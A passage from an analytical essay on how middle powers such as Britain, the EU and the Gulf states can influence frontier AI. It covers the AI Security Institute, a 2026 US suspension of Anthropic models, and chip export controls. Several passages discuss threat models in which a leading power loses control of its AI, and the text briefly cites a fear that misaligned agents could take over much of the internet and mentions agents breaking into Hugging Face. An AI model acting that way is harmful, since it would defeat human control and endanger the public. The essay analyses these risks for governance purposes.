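A middle power is a state with some weight in world affairs that nobody expects to build the leading AI. Examples include Britain, Japan, most EU members and the Gulf monarchies. In Maas's terms, such a state can be a key actor without being a player if it changes what the United States, China or their companies do. Of these states, safety-minded people put the most effort into Britain, which had DeepMind, universities with researchers on AI risk, and a government that a handful of advisers could reach.

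### Ten weeks in 2023

On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published plans to leave AI to existing regulators, with no new law. Ten weeks later, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

Several people had reached Sunak in between. In April the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". On 24 May Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis met Sunak in Downing Street, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. In June Sunak made Hogarth chair of a new taskforce on advanced AI, with £100 million to spend. Matt Clifford, who had co-founded a company that backs start-ups, helped to set up the taskforce and then prepared the summit as one of Sunak's two representatives. The taskforce's first outside partners included the Center for AI Safety and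 the group now called METR.

The British state relied on advisers from the same small circle as the AI laboratories. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and agreed to sell his stakes in companies that build models like Anthropic's. Clifford now leads international affairs at Anthropic (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). Neither fact shows that they gave bad advice.

They also had an easy case to make. Sunak liked technology and wanted a role for Britain after it left the EU, and ChatGPT had put AI in the news. Any rules that came out of a summit would fall mostly on American companies, so he risked little by listening.

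### What the Bletchley summit agreed

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that they would keep meeting, but the declaration did not limit what anyone could build. They also backed a regular scientific report on AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio.

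On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met the leading AI companies. They agreed that governments should test new models for dangers to national security before and after release, though the companies' commitment was voluntary.

The declaration's tone did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute survived two changes of prime minister and is the most durable result of the 2023 campaign.

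### The AI Security Institute

Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute at the time of the summit. It offered technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, so it could hire people government departments usually can't. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff.

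The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. The American body also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In October 2026 Britain announced another £120 million for its institute. On the same day it announced a biosecurity laboratory with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Reid. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, but they give the government another reason to stay on good terms with companies it must assess.

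Access to models depends on those good terms. Politico reported in April 2024, five months after Bletchley, that several companies had still not let the institute test a model before release. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called such testing a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. Access improved later that year, when the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

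In an evaluation from May 2026, the institute used its access to test a new version of Anthropic's Mythos on two "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack. The model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (results quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

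With only ten attempts, the true success rates could be anywhere from about 26% to 88% on the first range and 7% to 65% on the second (95% confidence intervals). The test therefore showed that the model could do these things, but gave only a rough idea of how reliably. A real network may also be harder to attack, because people are defending it. Still, Anthropic was giving Mythos only to selected partners at the time, so the public had few other independent measurements. The new version beat the one Anthropic had announced a month earlier, so an evaluator who tests a model only once, before its launch, soon has out-of-date results.

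The institute can warn ministers and, if it has had access to a model, publish what it finds. It can't make a company hand over a model, fix a weakness or delay a release.

Ministers have no such powers either. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but no government bill on frontier AI had followed by early December 2026. In September, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government said a ban was not the right approach. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that can't agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

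During 2026, companies were no longer entirely free to decide what to share with the institute. This weakens an argument for going without a law, which is that companies might share less with an institute that could punish them.

### The suspension of June 2026

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and its more widely available version, Fable 5, showed how far America's allies depended on Washington. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed letter", which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

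The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

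Allies got no special treatment. British users lost Fable along with everyone else, although Britain's institute had helped test its safeguards before the launch. The EU had been offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain and the EU both asked for exemptions. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* relays reports that Washington would refuse the British request and had discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with the EU without committing to one. New Statesman (2026) described a scenario in which the United States ranks its allies for access to AI, with Britain near the top because the two countries share intelligence, but that relationship made no visible difference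 in June.

The department lifted the order after 18 days. Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The quick reversal is less reassuring for allies than it looks. Anthropic had switched the models off for Americans too, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The order therefore hurt American customers, who could complain to their own government. If companies learn to check nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, which would harm the United States much less.

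Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Some British officials suspected that the White House had asked Anthropic to withhold access, but nobody confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times' reporting. OpenAI gave the institute early access to GPT-6 Astra in September.

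By 25 September the White House was openly involved and wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British saw them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute had done nothing wrong in the meantime, and no British minister had been able to stop it from losing access.

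Researchers at the University of Surrey concluded from the June suspension that Britain should negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A treaty would make a sudden cut-off more embarrassing for the United States, but it could not force the country to keep supplying a model it had come to see as a weapon.

### The Vassal's Wager

Losing one model for 18 days did little lasting harm, since users still had others. In 2025 Alex Amadori, Eva Behrens, Gabriel Alfour and Andrea Miotti modelled a much more serious dependence, in a world where superpowers race to build superintelligence. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building it, so the authors have a stake in the conclusion.

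The model assumes that the superpowers do not coordinate and that AI eventually does most AI research. The leader's advantage then keeps growing, and the race can end in three ways. A superpower that sees it is losing may attack the leader's programme and start a major war. If nobody attacks, the leader may gain a decisive advantage over every other state, or it may lose control of its AI, which could kill or permanently disempower everyone. A middle power is exposed to all three outcomes but has little say in them, because it is too weak to win the race or make a superpower stop.

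A middle power can still ally with one of the superpowers and hope that its ally wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the ally has to build advanced AI first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. Even then, the middle power has no protection if the ally later ignores its interests or violates its sovereignty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ally has a 60% chance of winning, a 70% chance of keeping control, an 80% chance of avoiding a major war and a 70% chance of treating its partners well afterwards. Multiplying these gives the wager about a 24% chance of success. The real odds could be worse, because a close and desperate race would make both war and loss of control more likely.

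An alliance is supposed to improve the last of these chances, which rests on a promise that nobody could enforce. DeepMind's founders had the same problem after they sold their company to Google, but they could at least withhold their work by resigning. A middle power would have nothing to withhold from a state with superintelligence.

### Does access to AI settle everything else?

The whole analysis depends on the assumption that access to the most capable AI overwhelmingly determines what happens between states. In a separate paper, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the view behind this assumption the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters believe that automated research makes a lead impossible to close, and that the leader can use that lead to build weapons that neutralise every opponent with little loss to itself.

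The first belief requires research to speed up in a particular way. Suppose capability A grows at a rate proportional to Aʳ, and a follower with the same resources is six months behind. It stays six months behind whatever r is, but the ratio between their capabilities depends on r. At r = 1, capability doubles at regular intervals, so if it doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. At r below 1, the ratio shrinks towards one. At r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the follower needs six months to double its capability, the leader, one doubling ahead, needs three months for its next doubling, then a month and a half, then about three weeks. In just over five months, the leader goes from twice to more than eight times as capable as the follower.

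A small lead therefore becomes decisive only if r is well above 1 and stays there. METR found that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, which is some evidence that research is accelerating. But Amodei estimates that Chinese laboratories are still within about a year of American ones, and followers can narrow a gap by copying, which the formula doesn't include.

The second belief is harder to test. A leader in AI would need chips, electricity and factories to turn good designs into military power, and getting those takes time even with excellent plans. Britain and France also have nuclear missiles on submarines, so a state that wanted to dominate them would first have to find the submarines or disable them. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect advanced AI to make this possible through cyberattacks, better sensors and missile defence. AI might eventually do so, but possibly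 years after it had taken over AI research, and other states could still bargain in the meantime.

People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" reject the assumption. They expect AI to take over much of people's work without overturning the existing economy or balance of power. Amadori and colleagues concede that if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research, outcomes are much harder to predict because no single factor decides them.

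The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that Washington can cut off its allies' access overnight. No country lost a war or suffered economic collapse without the model, so the suspension did not show that access is decisive. If access becomes decisive later, middle powers will have to use their influence before then.

### What they can bargain with

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that could pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

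| | Britain's AI Security Institute | The European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a model to test | Needs the company's agreement | Can demand access to a model sold in the EU |
| Getting documents | Can ask | Can demand them, and fine a company that refuses or misleads it |
| Acting on a bad result | Can publish it or advise ministers | Can require fixes, or have the model restricted or withdrawn in the EU |
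| Largest fine | None | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU could fine a company with revenue of $30 billion a year up to $900 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's law. Britain has more experienced testers than the EU, so the two would be stronger if they worked together.

These powers apply to models on the European market, so a company can avoid them by launching late or not at all in Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. The Act also largely leaves out models that a laboratory keeps for its own research, which could include the kind Amodei worries about most, AI that helps to build its successors. A threat to ban a model from Europe has even less force if the US government is already withholding it. The Trump administration has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European technology rules, so the EU has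 to weigh what enforcement might cost its exporters.

Other middle powers have companies that nobody can quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled good used in nuclear programmes has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the Netherlands could not easily use ASML against the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from its San Diego factory, and their most important buyer is in Taiwan. Chipmakers could also keep using their existing machines for some time, so a refusal to sell would slow AI only after a delay.

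The Gulf states have money and energy. Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. Abu Dhabi also plans a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, which would need about the output of five large nuclear reactors. An investor without voting control can influence a laboratory mostly while it is short of money, and Anthropic's stock-market listing raised more than any single fund could easily replace or threaten. A host government could threaten a laboratory more directly by cutting off a data centre's electricity, but it could probably do so only once, because the campus needs American chips and export licences. Gulf governments have also shown little sign of wanting to use their position to make AI safer.

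A group of middle powers could try to build its own frontier AI, but Belfield estimated that a training run at the 2030 frontier would need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Britain's latest addition to its fund for home-grown AI was £120 million, less than a thousandth of even $200 billion. Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Britain could narrow the gap by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. That would make a cut-off less damaging, but Britain would depend on whoever publishes the weights.

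Belfield proposed that allies join an American project instead. His plan has four institutions:

- national rules for training runs above a threshold of computing power
- an international agency to check those rules, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites
- an agreement that only countries with approved rules may import the best chips
- a joint public and private project, led by the United States, that would gradually take over frontier training from separate companies

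Belfield thought a joint project would be more legitimate and more secure than one run by a single company or state. Allies would get a share of the benefits and, depending on the terms, a say in decisions about safety. Joining would still be a version of the Vassal's Wager, because allies would depend on the United States to honour the terms. But they would at least be able to see what the project was building, which Britain could not count on in September 2026. The plan also assumes an American government that wants partners, and Belfield wrote it four months before Trump returned to office.

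### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to get the world's largest economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He announced this to a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026, after the institute warned him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute also said it was highly uncertain about the pace, according to International Business Times' *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

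10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should benefit. The government has so far only asked companies to cooperate, but it promised draft technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

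Seeking agreement from the United States and China gives each of them a veto. Trump has dismissed guardrails, and a Greek account of a Politico analysis says Burnham will probably avoid substantial moves in Miami and begin with private talks. One person familiar with the plans spoke of a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could go ahead without the superpowers if its members made access to their markets depend on common tests. Companies would find it much harder to give up the markets of Britain, the EU, Japan and Canada together than any one of them. Britain has started smaller. In November's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Cabinet Office, the two countries promised to explore cooperation on testing and computing power.

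Burnham's summit is due on 27 and 28 November 2027. Amodei feared that misaligned agents could take over much of the internet during a period that ends more than two months before the summit.

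## Chip controls: influence that needs no list of players

Controls on chips are the main answer to Constantin's problem of the unknown builder. Anyone who develops strong AI with methods like today's will need a lot of computing power (compute), and nearly all of it comes from a few kinds of specialised chip. A government that restricts the supply of these chips doesn't have to guess who will order them. For example, the United States introduced restrictions in October 2022, nine months before DeepSeek was founded, and they limited the chips DeepSeek could buy.

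### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips but doesn't make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them by printing fine patterns on silicon with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The chips also need fast memory, which three companies supply. AI developers buy the chips or rent time on them from cloud companies, which run large data centres. The United States can regulate chips made in Taiwan because its rules cover foreign goods made with American technology.

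| Stage | Main companies | Control aimed at China |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest patterns | ASML | ASML has never had a licence to sell its most advanced machines there |
| Manufacture | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind it | Manufacturers must check whom they are making an advanced chip for |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Licences since December 2024 |
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, and Google for its own use | Limits on sales since October 2022 |
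| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms | Limits on remote use since November 2026 |

The suppliers are older than most of their customers. ASML was founded in 1984, TSMC in 1987 and Nvidia in 1993, while six of the ten leading AI developers of 2026 are younger than Constantin's article. A 2015 list of suppliers might have named Intel instead of TSMC, because Intel was ahead in manufacturing at the time, but it would still be much more accurate today than a list of builders from the same year.

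### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a company can be prevented from getting chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model. It is quantifiable, because people can measure and report how many calculations a chip performs. Finally, a handful of firms dominate several steps of chip production.

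A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order, would be hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps 40% of that. Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s and around 40 megawatts of electricity, roughly what 30,000 American homes use.

Sastry and colleagues describe 12 ways to use these properties. For example, governments could keep an international register of chips or require several parties to approve a risky training run. Chips could also have physical limits on how many can work together, or a mechanism for disabling them remotely. The 19 researchers disagree about which of these, if any, would be desirable. They warn that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

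### How a threshold finds a new company

A law can define its target by the compute a model needs instead of by the developer's name. Training a language model takes roughly

C = 6 × N × D

calculations, where N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Each parameter takes about two calculations per token to make a prediction and four more to learn from the error. A developer chooses N and D before it starts, so it can tell whether a run will pass the threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10²⁵ calculations. This applies to a company founded last month as much as to Google.

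xAI is the kind of company such a rule catches. Within two years of its founding it had trained Grok 3, which used several times 10²⁶ calculations according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field.

Regulators would not have needed to know about DeepSeek for the European and American thresholds to apply to it, but both were too high to cover R1, the model that made the company famous. DeepSeek developed R1 from its V3 model, which used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training for R1 at only $294,000. The Commission can also designate smaller models as risky, but it would have to know about them first.

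### American export controls, 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. Its first major restrictions on AI chips came on 7 October 2022 and also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS has expanded them since then "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) was one of the larger expansions.

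| Date | What Washington did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted fast chips that also had fast connections to other chips | Nvidia sold China the H800, with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Limited total performance, which caught the H800, and barred sales anywhere to companies with Chinese headquarters | Nvidia sold the much weaker H20, and Chinese companies rented better chips abroad |
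| December 2024 | Added fast memory and more chipmaking equipment | China put more money into its own suppliers |
| January 2025 | Planned licences for chips worldwide, under Biden's AI Diffusion Rule | Industry and allies protested, and Trump's officials dropped it in May |
| January 2026 | Let Chinese companies apply to buy the H200, a better version of the H100 | Few H200s reached China |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote use, and required licences for five more countries | Existing data centres got 90 days to obtain licences |

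In late 2025, Donald Trump agreed to H200 chip sales to China after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions. Nvidia had to get the chips tested by an independent laboratory, ship China no more than half as many as it had shipped in the United States, and show that American customers would not have to wait longer. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that the government also took 25% of the revenue.

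From December 2025 to May 2026, officials then cleared 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). A single company using all the cleared chips together could have finished a run of 10²⁶ calculations in a little over three days. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

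Most of these chips probably never arrived. Kessler said in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August under Chinese import licences, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Business Today puts Nvidia's H200 sales to China at $2.4 billion for the three months to October, which would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

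Beijing therefore seems to have held back H200 sales in 2026 at least as much as Washington did. AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China, which wanted to develop its own chips.

### Renting what nobody may sell

It is harder to deny a company compute than to deny it chips. A Chinese company can train a model on a chip in Malaysia by paying to use it over the internet. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as American restrictions tightened. Exporting a chip to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary was illegal, but renting the same company time on the chip appeared to be allowed.

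The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to end this. A data centre anywhere now needs a licence if it uses American technology to provide more than a set amount of compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Online shops and social networks can still rent chips to recommend products and posts. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless they are for American companies.

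The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation relayed by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A run of 10²⁶ calculations would take more than ten years on that many chips. But DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which 750 similar chips could supply in about five months. The limit therefore keeps Chinese developers from training the largest models on rented chips, but still lets them train one like V3. They may also be able to rent from several data centres, because the limit applies to each one separately unless they share work.

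The Bureau may not have had the authority to issue this rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, and that it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The Bureau now says its October 2023 rule already covered such rentals. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice would have a good argument in court.

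### Smuggling and the Nvidia scandal

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many H100s could do almost five runs of 10²⁶ calculations at once. The range is wide because nobody tracks where chips go after the first sale.

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). In November 2026 Huang resigned from Nvidia over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China. He got his job back 11 days later. On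 1 December he testified that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that he had never believed she was a spy, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. But he accepted that some chips had ended up in China.

The scandal did more for chip controls in Congress than years of argument had. In 2025 Nvidia had helped to get the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first choice of its chips, removed from the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the measure, says the company spent $5 million lobbying against it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put three stricter measures into the new defence bill, though neither house had voted on it yet:

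- the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips a generation beyond the H200 to China for at least 18 months
- the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad
- the Match Act, under which Washington would negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then impose its own limits on their companies

Trump could veto the bill, but it also pays for the war in Iran. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would more or less have to sign it (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

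Nvidia and other companies had said that tracking chips might be technically impossible. Three days before Huang's public hearing, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software to track chips.

### The effect on Chinese developers

DeepSeek is a poor example of the controls failing, though people who think they failed usually cite it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to meet the 2022 rule and could sell legally until October 2023. V3's success shows that the first version of the controls still allowed sales of capable chips, but it is weak evidence of how well a developer would do without them.

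There is some evidence that Chinese developers were short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, but had gone back to Nvidia's after persistent failures. We can't know how far Chinese companies would have got without the controls. Four years after the first controls, Dario Amodei still put the American lead at no more than a year in nearly all cases, so any delay has been much shorter than a decade-long exclusion would suggest.

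China's own chips limit how long the controls can work. According to James's headline, they are cornering the Chinese market, while Bessent thinks they are probably "many years behind". Both may be right, because a company can dominate a protected market with an inferior product. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. His department approved more than four times as many American chips for China in the six months to May 2026.

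Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a captive market in which to improve. But Beijing was already restricting imports of the H200, so American permission to sell could not have taken much of the market from Huawei. Controls do, however, give Chinese companies a stronger reason to switch to Huawei, and once they have, Washington will have much less to withhold. Supporters of the Match Act want to delay that by making it harder for Huawei's suppliers to get equipment.

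### Two reasons for the same controls

American officials wanted an advantage over China. In September 2022, three weeks before the first restrictions, Jake Sullivan said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The November 2026 rule cites weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. These are mostly dangers from a hostile government using AI, rather than from AI escaping its makers' control.

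People worried about escape supported many of the same measures. Amodei wants a longer lead so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures in Congress would pass. He also expected concessions to Trump in return.

An alliance like this can win votes that safety-minded groups would lose alone, but its members want different things. Trump's officials dropped Biden's requirement for American companies to report large training runs but kept limits on China's. A rule designed to give America an advantage leaves the leading developers free to train whatever they like, even though the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

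The race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how chip controls could lose their benefit by making the teams more hostile. When the teams know each other's capability, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 give a 60% risk of disaster. If controls double the lead to 0.4, the risk falls to 20%. But if they also make the two teams fully hostile, the risk returns to 60%.

The government can also trade the controls for something else. In November, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, The Korea Times reported. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. Safety-minded groups could do little about any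 of this except argue for one side.

Sastry and colleagues' register of chips would need a way to track where the chips are. If Congress pays for tracking to catch smugglers, a later agreement between the United States and China could use the same technology to check that neither is secretly training a larger model than it promised.

### How long a threshold lasts

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute a language model needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold fall each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months per halving means a yearly fall of about 1.8 to 5.3 times. A higher estimate is about 6 times. Aaron Scher, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that the figure is 16 to 60 times for developers catching up with an ability that someone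 else has already reached.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, it takes log(m)/log(g) years to fall by a factor of m. The last column below applies this to the run of 10²⁶ calculations that needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a tenth is enough | Time until a hundredth is enough | H100s for the same result after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
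| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months | 3,200 |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months | 800 |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months | 110 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 8 |

If a regulator sets a threshold at one-tenth of the compute that some dangerous ability now requires, a developer could reach that ability without passing the threshold after 25 months at the slowest of these rates and after 7 months at the fastest. The limit on remote access has the same problem. At a rate of 6 times a year, about 800 rented chips would do in 2028 what took 29,000 in 2026.

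The highest rates probably can't last long, because followers catch up partly by training on the answers of stronger models, which gets them only as far as those models. So the table doesn't show that eight chips will soon be enough. But even at the slowest rate, a fixed threshold stays useful for only a few years.

A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would have many more models to check. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 45 and 148 models will have passed 10²⁶ calculations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 will have passed 10²⁵ (90% confidence intervals). If the calculations needed for a given ability fall sixfold each year, the regulator would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in 15 months to keep covering that ability.

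They also considered thresholds that rise with the largest model of the day. Counting only models within a factor of ten of the largest gives a median of about 15 each year, which a small agency could handle. But models drop off the list without becoming any safer. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, as they roughly have, today's largest model will drop off after 20 months.

Open weights can make a threshold obsolete sooner. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run it on a small fraction of the chips used to train it, and nobody can take the weights back. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average gap of around three months. That is shorter than Amodei's estimate for Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models,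 so the measures are evidently inconsistent. By either Epoch estimate, an ability only a few laboratories have today could be available to anyone with a modest server within about a year, unless developers stop publishing their strongest models.

### What the time buys

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long an embargo delays a developer. One with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present ability after 25 months if algorithms improve threefold each year, or after 15 months if they improve sixfold. If its supply of chips also doubles every year, through smuggling, renting or domestic production, these delays shrink to 15 and 11 months. Such a delay would be valuable to anyone who could use it to make AI safer, and it is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

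But the controls don't determine who builds strong AI. They have slowed Chinese companies, but they treat Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and any new American laboratory alike. Export controls apply to only some builders, unlike the measure in the worked example that followed Constantin's argument, which applied to all of them. A licensing law with a compute threshold would come closer to covering everyone, but somebody would still have to persuade the American government to pass it and the Chinese government to enforce something similar. If the compute needed for strong AI then fell to a few hundred chips, there would be far more possible builders than in 2015, and most of them would be below any threshold that regulators could realistically check.
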